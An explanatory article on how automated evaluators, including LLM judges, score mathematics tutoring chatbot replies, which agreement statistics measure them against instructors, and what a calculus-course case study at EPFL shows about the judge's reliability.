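# Automated evaluation of mathematics tutoring answers: what it measures reliably and what still needs human judgement

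## What is being judged, and how does an automated evaluator judge it?

Automated evaluation of tutoring answers means using a computer program to score a chatbot's replies to students. When a student posts a question on the course forum, a course-support chatbot (a system that answers questions about that one course) replies almost at once, and somebody then has to decide whether the reply was good. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova et al., 2026) describes a Calculus I course whose students posted nearly 700 questions in three weeks of exam preparation. Few teaching teams can check that many replies carefully, which is why large courses need automated evaluation.

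The answers being judged are a chatbot's tutoring replies, which are several paragraphs of prose with formulas in them. Programs have marked students' mathematics for decades, but a student's answer to an online exercise is usually just a formula. An automated evaluator is any program that scores a chatbot's reply without a person. Much recent work uses an LLM judge, which is a large language model (the same technology that runs the chatbot) prompted to score an answer against stated criteria.

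### One exchange, four ratings

On the calculus forum, every exercise has its own discussion space, which gives each question its context. In one exercise, students apply the quotient limit criterion to two series. The criterion compares a series with positive terms a_n to a familiar series with positive terms b_n. If the limit of a_n/b_n is a finite number above zero, the two series either both converge or both diverge. A student asked whether one may study the limit of b_n/a_n instead.

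The instructor answered in one sentence: yes, but it changes nothing, because what matters is that the quotient's limit is not zero. The chatbot used more than a hundred words. It also answered yes, and explained that if a_n/b_n tends to L, then b_n/a_n tends to 1/L, so if either quotient has a positive finite limit, the other does too. It added that limits of zero and infinity swap places and may leave the test inconclusive. Its conclusion repeated these points and advised the student three times to interpret the limit properly.

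Barghorn and colleagues had calculus instructors rate replies like this one on four scales.

| Dimension | What it asks | Score levels |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the mathematics in the answer right? | Fully correct; mostly correct; incorrect |
| Relevance | Does the answer stay on the question, without distracting material? | Clear and focused; verbose but relevant; partially focused; unfocused or misleading |
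| Completeness | Does the answer contain everything the question needs? | Complete; partially complete; incomplete |
| Intent alignment | Does the answer give the kind of help the student asked for? | Fully aligned; partially aligned; misaligned |

The paper prints the exchange without scores, so the ratings that follow are an illustration and not the instructors' own.

The long reply is fully correct, including its remark about edge cases. If a_n/b_n tends to zero and the series of b_n converges, the series of a_n converges too, but if the series of b_n diverges, the limit doesn't determine whether the series of a_n converges. The reply is more careful here than the instructor's sentence, which rules out a limit of zero but doesn't mention an infinite one.

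For relevance, the answer rates as "verbose but relevant". Both series in the exercise have an obvious series to compare with (1/n for the first, n^(-4/3) for the second), and the limit of the quotient is 1 in both cases, whichever series is the numerator, so the edge cases never arise. A strict reader might rate the answer one level lower.

The reply is complete because it says yes and gives the reason. A bare "yes" would have been just as correct and much more focused, but the student would not have learned why.

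Intent alignment is harder to judge, because the rater must first decide what the student wanted. The instructors chose from a list: explanation, hint, verification, correction, full solution, clarification, or other. If the rater takes the question as a request for verification, such as "am I allowed to do this?", the student needed only a short confirmation, and the reply is partially aligned. That level is for answers that treat the right topic in a different format from the one requested. The same reply is fully aligned if the rater guesses that the student wanted an explanation.

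A high score on one dimension does not guarantee a high score on another. One example comes from the training material for Barghorn and colleagues' chatbot, in which a language model expanded an instructor's short answers into longer ones. A student had asked whether the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem could be used to find the infimum and supremum (the greatest lower and least upper bounds) of the sequence a_n = (−1)^n + 1/n. The theorem guarantees that a bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence. The instructor replied that it is an existence theorem and does not help find things. The expanded answer instead computes the two bounds directly, without the theorem, as −1 and 1.5. Both values are correct, but the answer does not address the student's question about whether the theorem could find them.

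The expanded answer also wrongly treats the infimum as the sequence's minimum, with a value of −1 at n = 1. But a_1 is 0, and the sequence approaches −1 without reaching it. A program that checked only the two final numbers would accept this bad answer, an error called a false pass. An instructor would probably object, since a first calculus course tries to teach the difference between an infimum and a minimum.

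An answer can also miss the student's intent while doing well on the other three dimensions. Another student on the forum could not find a known series to compare with, had trouble with powers of 2 in the denominator, and asked for a hint. A full worked solution could be correct, complete and on topic, but it would take away the part of the exercise that the student wanted to do alone. Barghorn and colleagues report that the instructor deleted chatbot replies from the live forum less often for factual errors than for being too complex, though technically correct, or for answering a different reading of the question.

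### From string matching to language models

The simplest automated evaluator compares the answer with a reference answer that an instructor wrote or approved, and returns "true" if the two strings match character by character. It uses no mathematics, so it rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2.

Symbolic comparison can recognise equivalent answers written in different forms. STACK, an online assessment system for university mathematics, uses a computer algebra program to compare the student's answer with the teacher's. According to STACK's *Answer tests*, a test takes the two answers and any options, such as a number of significant figures, and returns true, false or fail, together with feedback for the student and a note for the teacher's records. The most common test subtracts one answer from the other and simplifies. If the result is zero, the two are equivalent, so (x − 1)(x +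 1) is accepted when the teacher's answer is x² − 1.

The standard test for algebraic equivalence sometimes accepts answers that should be rejected. For example, a teacher who asked for an expanded polynomial does not want the factored one back. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* therefore lists stricter and looser senses of "equal", from expressions with identical structure to expressions that match only after a change of variable names. The standard test can also fail to recognise that two expressions are equal. It cannot establish that the difference between the cube roots of √108 + 10 and √108 − 10 is exactly 2, a case that goes back to Cardano's *Ars Magna*. For such cases, STACK recommends adding a numerical test, which computes both values and checks that they agree to within a set tolerance.

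Students type a formula into a box, but a chatbot gives its answer within a sentence, so an automated evaluator has to extract the final answer from the text, parse it into a mathematical object and compare it with the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes failures at each step in an evaluator that the company, which hosts open AI models, had used to rank thousands of them on competition-style problems. The program looked for a fixed closing phrase, so it extracted nothing from a solution that ended "So it's 1/9". It could not parse a union of two intervals. Even when extraction and parsing worked, it treated 1/3 as different from 0.333333, and "k = 1" as different from 1. Hugging Face replaced it with a parser that handles all of these cases.

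Other equivalences depend on what the symbols mean. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that rule-based verifiers, which are programs that rely on hand-written equivalence rules, can miss that 0.5π equals 90° in a geometry problem, or that 3 hours equals 180 minutes. Such a rejection is a false alarm, meaning that the evaluator flags a good answer as bad. The reply to the student's question about b_n/a_n poses a more basic problem, because it has no final answer to extract apart from the word "yes".

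Text-similarity metrics compare the whole reply with the whole reference answer and return a number for how alike they are. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) distinguishes lexical metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and short word sequences, from semantic ones such as BERTScore. A semantic metric uses a language model to turn words into embeddings and measures the distance between them. Embeddings are lists of numbers that lie close together when words occur in similar contexts. For example, "diverges" and "does not converge" share no words, but their embeddings can still be close.

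Neither word overlap nor embedding similarity checks the mathematics. The instructor's reply about b_n/a_n has twenty words in the English translation. Deleting "not" leaves nineteen of them matching, but the sentence then wrongly tells the student to look for a limit of zero. The chatbot's correct reply would score far lower on word overlap, because most of its hundred-odd words don't appear in the reference. Embeddings help more with differences in wording than with the missing "not", because a statement and its negation are about the same things. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, similarly rejected exact match, BLEU and ROUGE for their own course because two good answers can differ in wording, structure and level of detail, and can even propose different solutions.

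An LLM judge takes text and returns text, which makes it the most flexible of these evaluators and the hardest to define precisely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the model gives one answer an absolute score. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers. In reference-guided scoring, it rates an answer relative to a reference answer included in the prompt. A forum that must decide about one reply at a time needs an absolute score, with or without a reference answer.

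Giving the evaluator a reference answer reduces much of its task to comparison. Without one, the model has to work out the mathematics itself, and it may miss mistakes in the chatbot's reply that it is prone to make too. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) used close to the simplest setup possible, in which the model receives the question, the answer and a verified answer, and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. But somebody has to write the reference, and on a live forum the student's question is new, so there usually isn't one when the chatbot replies. An instructor's answer is also only one of many good answers, and is often written in a hurry.

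The last family consists of classifiers trained on human labels. People rate many texts, and a model is trained to reproduce their ratings. It can then assign a label or a probability to a new text. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compare their judges with one such system, Google's Perspective API, which was trained on crowd workers' ratings to estimate how toxic a comment is. The most similar systems for mathematics are the trained verifiers that Huang and colleagues test, which are models with extra training on examples of right and wrong answers. Some return a verdict directly, and others write out their reasoning first. Barghorn and colleagues suggest training a classifier on instructors' ratings as future work. The drawback is that a classifier learns its standard from the labels. If a course's definition of a complete answer changes, someone has to label examples again, whereas with an LLM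 judge they can edit a sentence in the prompt.

### Inside a judge prompt

A judge prompt is a text with blanks that a script fills in for each new answer. The correctness prompt by Barghorn and colleagues begins with an instruction to act as a Calculus 1 instructor and evaluate rigorously. It then has four blanks for the context (the lecture excerpt or exercise), the student's question, the instructor's reference answer and the chatbot's answer. Next come the criterion, mathematical accuracy, with instructions for comparing the two answers, and the score levels, which are 2 for fully correct, 1 for mostly correct and 0 for incorrect. The prompt ends by specifying the output format as JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read, with one field for the reasoning and one for the score.

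Many judge prompts deliberately put the reasoning before the score, because a language model writes from left to right and a later score can depend on the reasoning. The template that Yamauchi and colleagues used likewise puts written feedback before the score, which is a whole number from 1 to 5. It describes each score level in words and sets the reference answer's score at 5. Most of these parts are optional, and Yamauchi and colleagues also ran versions without the reference answer, without the criteria and without either. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longer prompts include a handful of worked examples, which the calculus prompt lacks.

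Criteria and score levels deserve the closest reading because they determine what a score means. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) contrasts a prompt for simply choosing the better of two responses with one for scoring accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness separately. Separate scores can still overlap if the wording of their criteria does. The calculus prompt includes an instruction to focus solely on mathematical accuracy, but its description of level 1 gives "irrelevant phrasing" as an example of a minor mistake, and level 0 includes omissions that affect correctness or clarity. A low correctness score from this judge may therefore mean that the mathematics is wrong, that something is missing, or that the answer contains irrelevant phrasing.

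Van Mullem and colleagues deliberately combine the dimensions in a single score. Their judge rates from 0 to 5 how well a reply covers the core teaching points of an expert's answer, and 3 is the lowest score at which a reply is fit to show to a student. The prompt requires the model to list the core points, the missing points and the extra points, in that order, and then write a short justification before giving the score. Both missing and extra points can lower the score. Level 3 allows a few extra details, while level 2 is for answers that are too verbose and contain unnecessary details. This rubric would be an odd fit for the chatbot's reply about b_n/a_n, because a fully correct reply could pass or fail depending on its length.

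The prompt also leaves out the student's question, so the model can compare two answers but has no direct way to tell whether the student wanted a hint. In one of the paper's examples, a student's program computed the distance between two points on the globe, but it converted the angles to radians without storing the results. The expert's reference answer and a chatbot's reply both pointed this out, and the chatbot added that the program should round the final distance instead of cutting off the decimals. The judge listed the remark about rounding as an extra point and gave the reply a 4. But the exercise text, which was not in the judge's prompt, does require rounding. The student's code does cut off the decimals, so a student who fixed only the radians would still fail some of the tests. The expert who scored the same reply also gave it a 4.

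## How is agreement with instructors measured?

To find out whether to trust an automated judge, a course can compare the judge's scores with instructors' scores on the same sample of answers. The result is usually a single number, but several popular measures of agreement can make a nearly useless judge look good.

### One hundred answers

Suppose instructors read 100 chatbot answers and pass 85, while the judge passes 90. Both pass the same 80 answers and fail the same 5.

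| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors pass | 80 | 5 (false alarms) | 85 |
| Instructors fail | 10 (false passes) | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers that get the same verdict from the program and the instructors, which is 85% here. But a program that passed every answer would also reach 85%, because the instructors passed 85 of the 100 answers.

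Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As McHugh relates, the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out that raters who are merely guessing will still match now and then, and he wanted a statistic that took this into account. The formula is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. To get P_e, keep each rater's pass rate but assume that the two give out their verdicts independently. They would then both pass 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of the answers and both fail 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%, so P_e is 0.78. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. For the program that passes everything, P_e is 0.85, the same as P_o, and kappa is 0.

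Kappa therefore distinguishes the two evaluators, but it doesn't show what kind of mistakes the judge makes. The judge catches only 5 of the 15 bad answers, so 10 wrong or unhelpful replies reach students. It also flags 5 of the 85 good answers. A student may learn something wrong from a bad answer that passes, while a false alarm takes up an instructor's time, so a course needs both counts reported separately.

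Kappa also depends on the share of bad answers, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. If only 2% of answers were bad, percentage agreement would rise to 93% and kappa would fall to 0.13. A similar gap appeared in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a study of a hospital checklist. Eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, but a version of kappa for several raters was 0.027 because nearly all the ratings were the same.

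*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a measure that does not depend on the share of bad answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad answers that the judge catches and the share of good answers that it passes. The example judge scores 64%, and the program that passes everything scores 50%. In one of the paper's cases, two judges look for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which break a rule. The first judge misses 20 violations and raises 133 false alarms. The second misses 36 and raises 69. Plain accuracy favours the second judge (90% against 85%), while balanced accuracy favours the first (81% against 75%).

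Collot and colleagues prefer a single number because two rates can rank the same two judges in opposite orders. This suits their aim of comparing how often different models misbehave. Course staff who must decide which replies students may see are better off with both rates, because they can then choose how many false alarms to accept to avoid one false pass.

### Scores with more than two levels

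Most rubrics have more than two levels, and a judge that gives "mostly correct" instead of "fully correct" has made a smaller mistake than one that gives "incorrect". A common way to allow for this is to count two scores as matching if they differ by at most one point. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments (2025)* reports agreement this way for essay scores, partly because human raters were often inconsistent by a point themselves.

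On a three-level scale, however, "within one point" is a weak measure of agreement. A judge misses only by scoring 0 where the instructor scored 2, or the reverse. Two raters who pick scores at random are within one point of each other 78% of the time, and a judge that gives every answer the middle score is within one point of the instructor 100% of the time.

Weighted kappa gives partial credit instead. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering (2026)* uses the quadratic version, which is common in educational testing:

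κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here O_ij is the share of answers to which the human gave score i and the machine gave score j, E_ij is the share expected by chance, and N is the number of levels. On a three-level scale, a one-level disagreement has a weight of 1/4 and a two-level disagreement has a weight of 1. Linear weights would be 1/2 and 1, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper reports the weights.

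Two raters can have a high weighted kappa and still disagree often. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds? (2026)* compared a judge's scores with the consensus scores of five experts on a five-level scale. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.84, but the scores were identical only two thirds of the time. This level of agreement may be fine for tracking average quality, but it is more worrying if a course releases every reply above a cut-off, because a one-point difference at the cut-off changes whether the student sees the reply.

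Correlation coefficients don't show whether a judge is consistently too generous or too harsh. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while rank correlations such as Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau measure whether two raters rank the answers in the same order. Adding one point to all of a judge's scores changes none of these coefficients. On Van Mullem and colleagues' scale, where a reply needs a 3 to pass, a judge that always scored one point higher than the experts could have a perfect correlation with them and still pass every answer they gave a 2.

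*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a judge that scores consistently 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. The paper also tests 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers that three people had also scored against reference answers. For 36 models, the correlation with the average human score was at least 0.80, but only 27 of these also passed a check based on kappa.

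Ties cause another problem for rank correlations. With 100 answers and three possible scores, at least 34 answers must share a score. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers disagree about how well rank correlations work with so many ties.

*BenGER (2026)*, a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics for this reason. Correlations show whether the judge ranks answers as the reviewers do, the mean absolute error shows whether it is consistently stricter than they are, and kappa at the pass mark measures agreement on pass or fail, the decision that matters most to a candidate.

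### How well do instructors agree with each other?

A kappa of 0.32 counts as "fair" on a widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who offered no evidence for their cut-offs. A more useful standard is human–human agreement, which is how often qualified people agree with each other on the same answers. A judge at 0.32 is doing about as well as one could hope if two instructors reach only 0.35, but badly if they reach 0.80. In Han and colleagues' data, the average kappa between two people was 0.801. For essay marking, Christodoulou and Wheadon report in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026) that two people agree on which of two essays is better about 85% of the time, and that their AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time.

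With more than two instructors, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same answer, averaged over all pairs of raters. D_e is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random among the answers. Alpha works for ordered scores and any number of raters. It also handles missing ratings, which helps when each instructor has time for only part of the sample. In the 100-answer example, alpha is also about 0.32.

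Researchers should not report a single alpha for the instructors and the judge together, because good agreement among the instructors can hide a poor judge. With six instructors and one judge, only six of the 21 pairs of raters include the judge. Elangovan and colleagues add that alpha treats raters as interchangeable, whereas here the instructors' verdicts are the standard the judge has to meet.

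Instructors can also differ in strictness. If each scores different answers, those scored by the strictest instructor will look worse than they are. In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues use a statistical model to separate strictness from answer quality. In its basic form, the log-odds that a rater says an answer meets a criterion equal the answer's quality, minus the criterion's difficulty, minus the rater's strictness. Two experts rated 249 exchanges between students and a programming chatbot. Their estimated strictness hardly differed, but the criteria differed widely in difficulty.

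#### Agreeing with the majority

A judge can agree with a panel's majority more often than the panellists agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than they are. Suppose three instructors each give the right verdict on 80% of answers and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. The majority of the three is right about 90% of the time, because the other two usually outvote an instructor who makes a mistake. A judge that is also right 80% of the time will agree with the majority on 74% of answers. Even a judge that is right only 75% of the time would agree with the majority on 70% of answers, and so appear better than the instructors.

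Comparing the judge with instructors is fair only if both are held to the same standard. One option is to compare the judge with each instructor separately, as Han and colleagues did. Another is to leave out one instructor at a time and check whether that instructor or the judge agrees more closely with the rest.

Averages over all answers can also mislead, because contested answers make any judge look better. If two instructors disagree about whether to pass an answer, a coin toss will always agree with one of them. Elangovan and colleagues showed this effect in a dataset where five people had labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Over all items, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and that of a judge, Claude 3 Sonnet. On the most contested items, it was 0.04 among the people and 0.37 for the judge. On the 58%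 of items where all five people agreed, the judge still gave a different label 11% of the time. Those items were selected for perfect human agreement, so the judge can't be expected to match it, but these are its clearest errors and the overall figures don't show them.

### The same result again, or the right result?

Christodoulou and Wheadon distinguish between an assessment's reliability, which is whether repeating it gives the same result, and its validity, which is whether the result measures what it is meant to measure. In their extreme example, an AI that only measures the length of an essay would be highly reliable, but its marks would be a poor measure of the quality of the writing.

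Reliability is much easier to check, since anyone can run a judge twice. Elangovan and colleagues collected 20 labels per item from Claude 3 Sonnet, with settings that allowed the labels to vary. Alpha was 0.96 for agreement among the model's labels and 0.72 for its agreement with the human majority. A second reading may correct people's mistakes, which are often random, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes because they are more often systematic.

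*University of Cambridge's AI in university assessment* found that AI systems put university work in the same degree band as human markers only 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university. The systems gave marks closer to the middle of the range and did worst on the strongest and weakest students. A University of Cambridge report on AI marking found that the systems gave higher marks to longer essays, and that their marks were consistent over time but closer to another AI system's marks than to a human marker's. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

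Agreement with instructors is the usual evidence that an automated judge of tutoring answers is valid, but its value as evidence depends on what the instructors were scoring. If they lower correctness scores for rambling answers, a judge that has learned to do the same will agree with them without measuring correctness.

### How much can a small sample show?

Instructors' time is expensive, so a course may have only 50 to 150 answers to compare. If the observed agreement is 85%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points for 50 answers, 7 for 100 and 6 for 150. With 100 answers, the true agreement rate could reasonably be anywhere from 78% to 92%.

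Kappa is even less certain. Medical Algorithms approximates its standard error as the square root of P_o(1 − P_o) / (n(1 − P_e)²), where n is the number of answers. For the example judge, the standard error is 0.16 and the 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.00 to 0.64, so the sample of 100 answers barely distinguishes the judge from the program that passes everything, which has a kappa of 0.

The most important number, the share of bad answers the judge catches, is based on the smallest sample. The judge caught 5 of 15, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere between about 15% and 58%. To measure a catch rate of one third to within 10 percentage points, instructors would need about 85 bad answers. If 15% of answers are bad, they would have to read nearly 570 answers to find that many.

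Including more answers that look bad can save time. Percentage agreement and kappa from such a sample would not apply to the whole forum, because both depend on the share of bad answers. The catch rate can still apply if the added answers are typical of the bad ones on the forum and not just the most obvious failures. Scoring four properties of each of 100 answers doesn't solve the problem either, because the 400 scores are not independent observations.

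### Testing whether a judge can replace an instructor

None of these statistics has a natural threshold for when a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three human raters, and 50 to 100 items are enough in most cases.

With three instructors, the test works as follows:

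1. Leave out one instructor. For each answer, count how many of the other two gave the same score as the judge, and how many gave the same score as the instructor who was left out.
2. The judge wins the answer if its count is higher, and the instructor wins if theirs is higher. A tie counts as a win for both.
3. Compare the two win rates with a t-test. The judge may fall short by a margin ε, because it is so much cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
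4. Repeat this for the other two instructors, and correct for having run three tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the instructors, which here means two of the three.

Suppose the judge and one instructor tie on 85 of 100 answers, the judge does better on 6, and the instructor does better on 9. If ties count as wins for both, their win rates are 91% and 94%. With a margin of 0.2, the judge easily succeeds against this instructor, but with a margin of 0.1 it fails once the correction is applied. Because the margin can decide the result, a course should set it before looking at the data.

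The margin of 0.2 makes the test especially easy to pass when most answers are good. If all three instructors fail the same 10 answers out of 100, a program that passes every answer ties with them on 90 and loses on 10. Its win rate is 90%, against 100% for the instructors. That difference is within the margin, so the program passes the test without catching any bad answers. Calderon and colleagues found a similar problem in ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their source. People gave the top score 89% of the time, and the only model that passed the test on this property gave the top score to nearly every summary. They offer a version of the test that gives rare scores more weight, which is better suited to a course whose chatbot is usually right.

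*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that handles this case better. It measures how much a panel's agreement falls when the judge replaces one person. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of the answers, with repeats allowed, and picks three human scores for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, swaps one of the three scores for the judge's, and calculates alpha again. The judge passes if the swap increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10% in at least about 95% of these rounds. When three instructors agree perfectly, disagreement is zero, so the allowed increase is also zero. The program that passes everything would cut alpha from 1 to about 0.47 and fail.

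This test doesn't require the same people to score every answer, so it suits a teaching team that divides the scoring. Omar and colleagues recommend it only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that scored at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. About 100 items were often enough. Like any test based on human scores, it cannot detect a mistake that the judge and the instructors share.

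Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed the test in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. The task made the largest difference. Every judge passed the test on a set of restaurant reviews, but none did on a set about persuasion, so a course needs to run the test on its own students' questions.

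## What did instructors and an LLM judge agree on in a calculus course?

The calculus forum described earlier serves a course of 610 students at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Barghorn and colleagues built a chatbot for it. Experienced instructors and an LLM judge then scored the same replies to 150 student questions. The paper concludes that automated checks are "reasonably dependable" for correctness and weaker for everything else, but its results cast doubt on the claim about correctness.

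The chatbot is a small language model (14 billion parameters) that the team trained further on 2,588 past exchanges between students and instructors. The paper's closing section gives 150 more, 2,738, presumably because that count includes the test questions. The instructors' answers averaged 82 tokens (words or pieces of words) in English translation, but the expanded versions used for training averaged 1,337, which helps explain why so many of the chatbot's replies are long.

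Five Calculus I instructors rated the replies for correctness, relevance, completeness and intent alignment, and compared each reply with the course instructor's answer. All five rated the same 50 questions, so the other 100 have ratings from fewer people. Barghorn and colleagues compared the LLM judge's ratings with the instructors' majority rating.

The judge saw the instructor's answer too, but it is unclear which model was the judge. Two figure captions name o4-mini, a third names 4o-mini, and the limitations section names GPT-4o. All three are OpenAI models from 2024 or 2025, but they differ a lot in mathematical ability. Only o4-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In Barghorn and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved 17% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students,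 and their chatbot solved 63%. If GPT-4o was the judge, it was checking answers from a model much better at mathematics, with only the instructor's short answer to help.

### How closely the instructors agreed

The table shows how many of the 50 shared questions the instructors agreed on. Barghorn and colleagues report percentages, which correspond exactly to these counts.

| | All 50 | 15 easy | 20 medium | 15 hard |
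|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 46 (92%) | 14 | 19 | 13 |
| Relevance | 31 (62%) | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Completeness | 43 (86%) | 12 | 17 | 14 |
| Intent alignment | 45 (90%) | 14 | 18 | 13 |
| Comparison with the instructor's answer | 43 (86%) | 14 | 18 | 11 |

On relevance, the instructors said in interviews that extra length could be helpful or unnecessary, depending on the question. They agreed least on easy questions, where they also found that the chatbot tended to explain too much. Experienced teachers differ on whether a long, accurate explanation of something simple is a fault.

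Completeness doesn't have this problem to the same degree. Barghorn and colleagues group it with relevance as one of the "more subjective dimensions", but the instructors agreed about completeness on almost as many questions as about correctness. If a judge disagrees with them about whether something is missing, differences in taste are a weak explanation.

The table's caption, "Agreement (%) across annotators", leaves unclear how many of the five instructors had to give the same rating for a question to count as agreed. A majority would be a very weak criterion. If five people rated replies at random, in the proportions that the instructors used for all 150 replies, at least three would give the same correctness rating on about 93% of questions and the same completeness rating on about 84%. These figures are close to the published percentages. Experienced instructors surely agree about calculus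 more than random raters do, so the criterion was probably stricter than a majority. Still, the human figures are not directly comparable with the judge's, which show how often one rater matched the majority.

### How good the replies were

The instructors rated 113 of the 150 replies fully correct (75.3%), 18 mostly correct (12%), and the other 19 incorrect. They rated 96 complete (64%), 22 partially complete, and 32 incomplete. For relevance, they rated 50 clear and focused, 65 verbose but relevant, and the other 35 lower.

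Only 67 replies (44.7%) fully matched the kind of help the student wanted. At least 46 replies were fully correct but did not fully match it. About half of the students' questions (49%) asked for an explanation, and the chatbot handled those well, along with requests for corrections and full solutions. It did worse with requests for verification (24% of questions), hints (9%) and clarification, where a good reply is often short. The prompt included the instruction to "mainly give hints" twice, but the instructors found that the chatbot usually gave extended explanations.

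The instructors preferred the course instructor's answer to the chatbot's in 64% of cases. They attributed this partly to correctness and partly to how well the answer suited the student, since an instructor who sees that a student needs a quick confirmation will give just that.

### The judge and a constant answer

The judge gave the same score as the instructors 55.3% of the time, averaged over correctness, relevance and completeness. An evaluator that always gives the instructors' most common rating is the equivalent here of the program that passes everything.

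| | Most common instructor rating | Agreement if always given |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Fully correct | 75.3% |
| Relevance | Verbose but relevant | 43.3% |
| Completeness | Complete | 64.0% |
| Average | | 60.9% |

The constant answer matches the instructors' labels more often than the judge does. This assumes that the quality ratings and the comparison with the judge use the same majority labels, which seems likely because both cover the same 150 replies. The instructors' relevance scale has four levels, but Barghorn and colleagues describe the judge's disagreements as differences on a three-point scale. If they merged two of the four levels, the constant answer's agreement on relevance could be higher than 43.3%, but not lower.

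The judge must do worse than the constant answer on at least one of correctness, relevance and completeness, but the average doesn't show which. If the judge had matched the constant answer's 75.3% on correctness, it would have averaged only about 45% on relevance and completeness, where the constant answer averages 54%.

The judge's scores probably contain some information about quality. They agreed with the instructors' scores 55.3% of the time on average, while random scores in the instructors' proportions would agree about 47% of the time. Always choosing the most common rating would have matched 25 more of the 450 scores, but that gap could be chance in a sample of 150 replies, and choosing that rating requires knowing the instructors' ratings in advance. Still, 55.3% agreement is weak evidence that a course could rely on the judge.

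### Can a course depend on the correctness scores?

Barghorn and colleagues cite the rarity of large disagreements as evidence that the judge and the instructors agreed on correctness. The judge gave the lowest score to 10 replies (6.7% of all replies) that the instructors had rated fully correct. It gave the highest score to 6 replies (4%) that the instructors had rated incorrect.

The 4% figure is small because it is a share of all 150 replies, only 19 of which were incorrect. If the 4% and the 19 are based on the same majority labels, the judge gave a perfect score to 6 of the 19 incorrect replies, nearly a third. With so few incorrect replies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 54%. Even at 15%, a course would be giving full marks to a lot of bad answers.

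Large disagreements are also easy to keep rare when most replies are good. The judge disagreed with the instructors by two levels on 16 replies. A program that called every reply fully correct would do so on 19, and random scores in the instructors' proportions would do so on about 29. The judge's total is therefore not much evidence that it is dependable. However, it is better than the program at noticing that something is wrong, since all 19 of the program's errors would be false passes, while 10 of the judge's 16 were false alarms.

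The false passes matter even though there were only six. The instructors said that the chatbot's errors were usually subtle and that a student working alone might not notice them. In a survey of 105 students who had used the forum, 39% said they trusted the chatbot's answers without double-checking them. Barghorn and colleagues don't say whether the six errors the judge missed were subtle, but students most need an outside check for subtle errors.

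Barghorn and colleagues also suggest using automated evaluation to filter out clearly unacceptable replies. Filtering out every reply with this judge's lowest correctness score would have removed 10 fully correct replies and at most 13 of the 19 incorrect ones, because the other 6 had received full marks. At most 57% of the removed replies would therefore have been incorrect, and fewer if the filter also removed some that were mostly correct. That is too many mistakes for automatic deletion. The score might still be a reasonable way to choose which replies an instructor reads first, because only 13% of all replies were incorrect.

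#### Different criteria for the same word

Some of these disagreements may come from the rubric. The instructors could record missing or distracting material on separate scales, so their correctness rating only had to cover the mathematics. The judge's score levels also cover irrelevant phrasing and omissions, despite the instruction to judge only the mathematics. An omission can reduce the score to zero, and any computational slip lowers it by a point.

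Other parts of the prompt also give the judge competing instructions. Under the general instructions at the start, the judge should consider accuracy, clarity and thoroughness. In a later step, it should assess clarity and relevance, without penalising length unless it causes confusion or brings in unrelated content. The judge must also be "meticulous and critical".

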